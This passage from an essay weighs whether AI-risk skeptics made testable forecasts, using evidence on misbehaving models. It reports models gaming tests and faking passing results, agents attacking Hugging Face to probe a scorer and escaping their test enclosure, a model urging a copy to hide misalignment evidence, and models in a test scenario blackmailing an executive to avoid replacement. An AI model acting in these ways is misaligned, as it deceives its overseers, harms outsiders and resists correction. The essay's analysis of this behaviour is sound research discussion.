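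METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. On its own, this argument would mean that no result could reassure anyone, but METR gives a specific reason for concern. OpenAI's incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also says that deep access to a company's internal systems could settle the question. Without such access, the zero for GPT-6 Astra is difficult to interpret.

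Cheating is also harder to detect in more complicated work. Zhong and colleagues asked language models to look for cheating in their impossible tasks. The models caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the short puzzles, but only 42 to 65 percent on the software projects, which more closely resemble real employment.

Catching a fault doesn't always keep a model out of use either. GPT-5.6 Sol became a public product despite a known fault. One can defend releasing it, since a coding assistant that sometimes cheats is still useful and its customers can check the work. But in that case the filter let the model through because its fault seemed tolerable, which is a weaker safeguard than Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

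### Harm during a test, and a release that OpenAI cancelled

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to reconcile with the filtering argument. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally unsolvable. These agents were in much the same position as the models in *ImpossibleBench*, except that their efforts to get a passing score did harm outside the test.

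These agents were being tested and held no important position, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's argument a fault should have done little damage. The incident was far smaller than a catastrophe, and OpenAI learned about the fault from it, so a defender could count it as the kind of early warning Brooks expects. But the test environment was supposed to contain the fault as well as reveal it, and outsiders suffered some of the damage.

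The filter seems to have worked better two months later. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes OpenAI's decision to drop a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Pinker, Garfinkel, and Narayanan and Kapoor would all have predicted a decision of this kind.

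A cancelled release is only moderate evidence for the skeptics' view, because most people who worry about AI risk also expect companies to catch some faulty models, especially when the models misbehave openly and the company has just been publicly embarrassed. The two sides disagree about the faults that nobody finds, and a list of cancelled releases can't show how many of those there are. Estimating that number would take random audits of systems already in important use.

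The claim that testing catches many faults, and that companies sometimes act on them at real cost, still holds. Evidence from July 2026 contradicts the idea that a faulty system can do no serious harm until somebody puts it in charge of something. The forecast about hospitals, banks and power grids is still untested, since all of these cases involve models under evaluation or coding tools. None involves a system that gamed its objective in a critical job after its operator had come to trust it.

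## Did the skeptics treat such findings as tests, and did they owe a forecast at all?

Vague claims often become clearer when the people who made them have to respond to an awkward result. They might admit the claim was wrong, say the result supports it, or say the claim doesn't cover those systems. Silence shows little, because someone may not have seen a finding or may have other work to do. Mitchell, LeCun and Brooks have all commented on misbehaving language models since 2025.

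### Mitchell's two causes

Mitchell (2025), in *人工智能聊天机器人为何会撒谎*, the Chinese translation of her column in *Science*, describes chatbots that deceive their users. When a colleague asked Claude to collect data from a website, it returned perfectly formatted data that it had made up. ChatGPT praised a writer's essays, assured her that it had read every word, quoted lines that weren't in them, and finally admitted that it couldn't open them.

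Mitchell's most serious case is an experiment at Anthropic. Testers told models to play "Alex", a company's AI with the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness, and to consider how its situation affected its ability to pursue that goal. Alex then read emails showing that the company planned to replace it with a system that had a more global outlook, and that the chief executive was having an affair. Mitchell says the models threatened the executive in almost all the tests. Alex resembles the coffee robot more than the boat agent, because being shut down would stop it from pursuing its goal.

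Mitchell doubts that these models have humanlike desires and offers two simpler explanations for their behavior. One is role-play. Models learn from human writing to continue a text in whatever role the prompt sets, and science fiction is full of AI systems that attack people to protect themselves. Anthropic itself suggested that the testers had packed the important details so closely together that the model was likely to use all of them. The other explanation is training on human feedback. People tend to prefer answers that are polite, encouraging and in line with their own views, so models learn to flatter and sometimes to invent results instead of admitting failure. This behavior fits the definition of specification gaming, because the model earns a high score (people's ratings) without serving the purpose (honest help).

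She doesn't present any of this as a test of her 2019 argument about superintelligence, and she doesn't need to, since she placed generally intelligent machines decades or centuries away. But researchers could test her explanation. If role-play causes the blackmail, the blackmail should become rare when the same facts are scattered through months of dull emails and nobody tells the model to think about its own situation. If human feedback causes the invented results, models trained without it should invent fewer.

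Neither cause explains the gaming of coding tests very well. Flattery doesn't work on an automatic test, and a request for a faster graphics routine doesn't resemble the start of a story about a rogue machine. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming after extra training on problems with checkable answers, which suggests that training with automatic graders is a third cause.

Role-play is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a model playing a blackmailer sends the same email as one acting to preserve itself. The difference matters mainly to engineers who need to know when to expect such emails. Mitchell seems to accept this. She warns that the move towards agents may expose more misbehaviour, says there is still no effective way to prevent it, and approvingly cites a paper arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Her level of worry may surprise readers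 who know only her op-ed, which was about a different danger.

### LeCun and Brooks find support

LeCun excludes language models from his claim about safe, objective-driven machines, but he also makes claims about those models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in April he warned that almost no agentic system can predict the outcome of its actions, and that this "might be dangerous". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three months later, so he can fairly say he warned people about agents.

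LeCun's reason fits the evidence on gaming less well than his warning does. A model that writes a function to count its own calls, and changes the answer each time to satisfy contradictory tests, has accurately predicted what the tests will do. Better prediction would help such a model find more exploits, and better estimates of the harm to the town would not make the dam controller give that harm any weight. LeCun could reply that agents predict what happens inside a test but not the damage outside it. Researchers could check this by having agents write down the likely effects of each plan before carrying it out. LeCun's diagnosis is right if agents that do harm usually predicted none, but if they predicted the harm and went ahead, their goals are at fault.

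After the attack, LeCun blamed the badly designed enclosures around the agents. Lakatos would have accepted this explanation if it predicted something new. It could, because it implies that a well-designed enclosure would contain similar agents. But someone would have to describe a well-designed enclosure before the next escape, because otherwise any enclosure that fails could be called badly designed afterward.

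Brooks first reviewed his prediction about boxing in language models in January 2026, about nine months after he made it. He cites several signs of progress: Google's Gemini now links to its sources, many companies are trying to restrict what their models can say and do, and one firm has advertised on San Francisco buses with slogans such as "Get your AI to behave". These are reasonable signs that companies want guardrails but poor evidence about whether guardrails work, since a firm could sell many unreliable ones.

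Brooks is more willing than most forecasters to admit mistakes. Looking back at his 2018 predictions, he judges that he was a little too optimistic overall, and that SpaceX's plans have moved more slowly than even his cautious forecasts. He also didn't foresee the growth in launches of its Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by 2018 and has now flown 582 times. He could find these errors because he had written down what would happen and when. A prediction of "lots of mechanism" is harder to check because it doesn't include those details.

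### Pinker's chain of assumptions

Pinker's best-known recent statement on the subject dates from early 2023, before most of the evidence about gaming by capable language models, so it can't count as a response to that evidence. Hanania writes in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence* that it came out of an email discussion about diminishing returns to intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces the harshest paragraph. In it, Pinker writes that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another, a deduction that "exponentiates our ignorance with each link". He also accuses them of ignoring the countless messy physical and human obstacles to any plan.

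The complaint has a sound mathematical basis. Suppose that catastrophe requires five things:

1. People build a very powerful machine.
2. Its objective is wrong.
3. It understands what they meant and pursues the objective anyway.
4. It finds a way to do enormous harm.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

If each step has a 50 percent chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all five is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, it is about 33 percent. A long chain therefore lowers the probability of disaster, by an amount that depends on each step's probability. There may also be several chains that lead to disaster, and their probabilities would partly add up.

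Pinker could use this arithmetic to treat the new findings as tests. They bear most directly on the third step. If a reader started with 50 percent for every step and the findings persuaded them to raise the third to 90 percent, their total would rise from 3.1 to 5.6 percent. Pinker's paragraph contains no probabilities, so nobody can work out how far his own estimate should move.

Pinker came closer to a forecast in an interview that *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023) quotes. He called the idea of a general artificial intelligence "incoherent" and said that we have, and probably always will have, devices that beat people at some challenges and not at others. A machine that beat people at everything would refute this, or at least the "probably always" part. But specification gaming doesn't require such a machine. Systems with very uneven abilities can fake a test, including Codex,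 which produced a fake compiler.

### Can readers score predictions the skeptics never stated?

The skeptics arguably did make tacit predictions that readers can now score, since people who tell others not to worry presumably expect the worrying thing not to happen. On that basis, the expectation that capable machines would understand instructions has held up well, but the expectation that they would then comply has held up badly. LeCun's view that people can repair known faults has held up fairly well, and his view of how carefully engineers work rather badly.

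But these are derived forecasts. A different reader might have chosen HCAST, where o3 rarely gamed its tasks, instead of RE-Bench, where it often did, and reached the opposite verdict about compliance. Pinker never agreed to either test. These scores are much more useful for deciding which arguments to keep using than for judging who was a good forecaster.

The skeptics made some claims that could be refuted. LeCun's claim that a specialised machine will always beat a general one with similar resources could easily prove false, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about over-literal systems concerns products that companies already sell. The remarks about how easy safeguards will be, however, cannot be refuted.

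A reader of the 2019 debate explained why such remarks carry little information. People who divide up work tend to think that other people's part is simple. An editor may think of a newspaper's articles as "just journalism", while the journalist knows how much can go wrong. Similarly, researchers who build capable systems think that someone can just add safeguards, while researchers who build safeguards say that building them is hard. The reader pointed out that people who believe their own job is hard would say so whether or not the world was heading for a crisis.

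That criticism was aimed at people who worry about AI, but it applies equally to LeCun. Suppose an engineer who doesn't work on safety has an 80 percent chance of calling safeguards easy if they are easy, and a 70 percent chance if they are hard. Hearing such an engineer call them easy gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.14, which would raise an undecided person's belief that they are easy from 50 percent to 53 percent. Another reader objected that safety researchers may have chosen their work because they already thought the problem was hard. Their opinion would then be more than a by-product of the job, but the field would also consist mostly of people who hold it, whether or not the problem is hard.

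### The case for owing nothing

A third possibility is that the skeptics owed nobody a forecast, because the burden of proof lies with whoever asserts the danger. Brooks gives a good argument for this in his 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review. He imagines handing Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton could not explain it, so he would not know its limits. He knew prisms work forever, so he might assume the phone would too and not realise it needs charging. Having seen it produce light without fire, he might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold.

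Brooks thinks people who fear artificial general intelligence are in much the same position. When he doubts them, they tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, and he replies that this is not an argument. It would be unfair to demand a forecast from him about a machine that they describe as more powerful whenever he names an obstacle.

LeCun similarly wrote in the 2019 thread that until somebody has at least a hint of a design for an autonomous, intelligent machine, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". One sympathetic reader compared this to designing a nuclear reactor without knowing any nuclear physics. An honest engineer in that position would decline to estimate the reactor's failure rate.

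The investor Marc Andreessen put the demand most bluntly in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. "What is the testable hypothesis?" he asks. "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know we were entering a danger zone, and complains that the usual answer is that he can't prove it won't happen. He points out that some people worried about AI want drastic measures, including military strikes on data centres. People who want governments to use force do owe a very good reason, and that reason must be falsifiable.

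A skeptic may not know where to find that reason. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text to respond to. They have an interest in the matter, since they wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Their complaint is still reasonable, because anyone who refutes one version of the argument may be told that the serious version is somewhere else.

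### Doubting a danger and denying it

Together these arguments make a good case for someone who is merely unconvinced, and who therefore doesn't need to predict anything. But the skeptics often said more. LeCun wrote that the dangerous behaviours are "easily avoidable", which is a claim about engineering, and he bears the burden of proof for it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his remark about angels. If nobody knows enough about future machines to say that they will be dangerous, LeCun can't know that simple terms will make them safe.

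Russell denied that people need a design before they can see a problem. He argued in the same thread that his concern applied to any system that optimises a fixed objective, which covered nearly every AI system at the time, and that the issue was what would happen as such systems got better at optimising. This answers LeCun only in part, because the size of the problem might still depend on details of the design.

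Andreessen also went beyond doubt by claiming that AI has no goals and doesn't want anything because it isn't alive, and that it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. This is hard to square with his own questions about falsifiability, because if only living things can have goals, no machine's behaviour could prove him wrong. The boat agent wasn't alive either, and it still circled the lagoon for points, whether or not we call that a goal.

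Jacobs objects that Andreessen promised to consider the arguments on their merits and then mostly attacked the people who make them, comparing them to a cult. Jacobs makes this objection even though he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis was fair, and by 2023 it had at least a partial answer. Krakovna and colleagues had already expected specification problems to grow with capability, and Bostrom had argued that a machine might know what its designers meant and not care. Researchers have since tested versions of both ideas, finding mixed results for the first and clear examples of the second. Nothing comparable exists for the claim that AI could cause extinction, so Andreessen's demand still applies to it.

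A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues rejects the demand altogether, arguing that it is unreasonable to insist in advance that only empirical evidence counts. The commenter is right about some questions. For example, Skalse's theorem shows when a score is hackable without an experiment. But an argument from premises can't establish how often training produces a system that exploits such a score, which is mostly what the practical dispute is about.

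The burden of proof is also a better guide to belief than to action. A government that has to decide whether to pay for a precaution can't wait until one side has proved its case. Suppose the precaution costs c a year and would remove a fraction r of a yearly risk p of a disaster that costs D. On average it pays for itself if

p × r × D > c.

If a precaution costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster, the break-even value of p is 0.1 percent a year. Someone who opposes the precaution because the risk is too small is therefore implying that p is below 0.1 percent. But they may instead oppose it because they think it wouldn't work, or that the money would do more good elsewhere. Pinker made an argument of the second kind in 2023, when he called fantastical AI scenarios a dubious use of brilliant people's careers.

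By the same calculation, a ban that cost $500 billion a year and removed the whole risk would be worth it only if p were above 5 percent. Advocates of a ban therefore owe a better-supported forecast than advocates of a modest research programme, and Andreessen was right to press hardest on the most extreme proposals.

### The other side's commitments

Russell's coffee example is no better a forecast than Pinker's charge of self-refutation. Its conclusion follows from the definitions in his model, so no robot's behavior could refute it, and it doesn't show how often companies will build such a robot. Russell did look ahead in the 2019 thread, where he wrote that building machines with fixed objectives would become "even more untenable" as the machines became more powerful. That implies a direction, but he gave no rate or date.

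The literal-goal scenarios had no dates either. Bostrom's paper-clip scenario doesn't specify when, or whether, such a machine would arrive. Its defenders can fairly say that a thought experiment is meant to illustrate a kind of failure, not to predict one. Pinker can use the same defence, since he was answering a thought experiment rather than a dated prediction. In the 2023 forecasting project, both the worried participants and the skeptics gave probabilities and deadlines once the organisers asked for them.

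The lack of forecasts is not evidence that the skeptics argued in bad faith or were wrong about the danger. Both sides were mostly arguing about machines that didn't exist. People who told stories about literal-minded machines also don't get full credit for predicting o3's behaviour, because o3 understood its instructions, unlike the machines in some of those stories.

The skeptics' choice of words is harder to excuse. The claim that a machine might pursue a bad objective is weak, and one plausible example is enough to support it. Calling such a scenario "self-refuting", or the behaviour "easily avoidable", is a claim about every such machine that anyone might build. Anyone who makes this stronger claim should expect to defend it against more cases, and shouldn't retreat to mere doubt when one turns out badly. Worried people who move from "might" to "almost certainly will" take on the same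 obligation.

LeCun's remark about angels still applies to the objective-driven machines he wants to build and to any superintelligence, but no longer to language-model agents, which companies sell and researchers test every month. Someone who says today that gaming by these agents is temporary, or that it will get worse with every generation, can state that as a forecast with a benchmark, a rate and a year.
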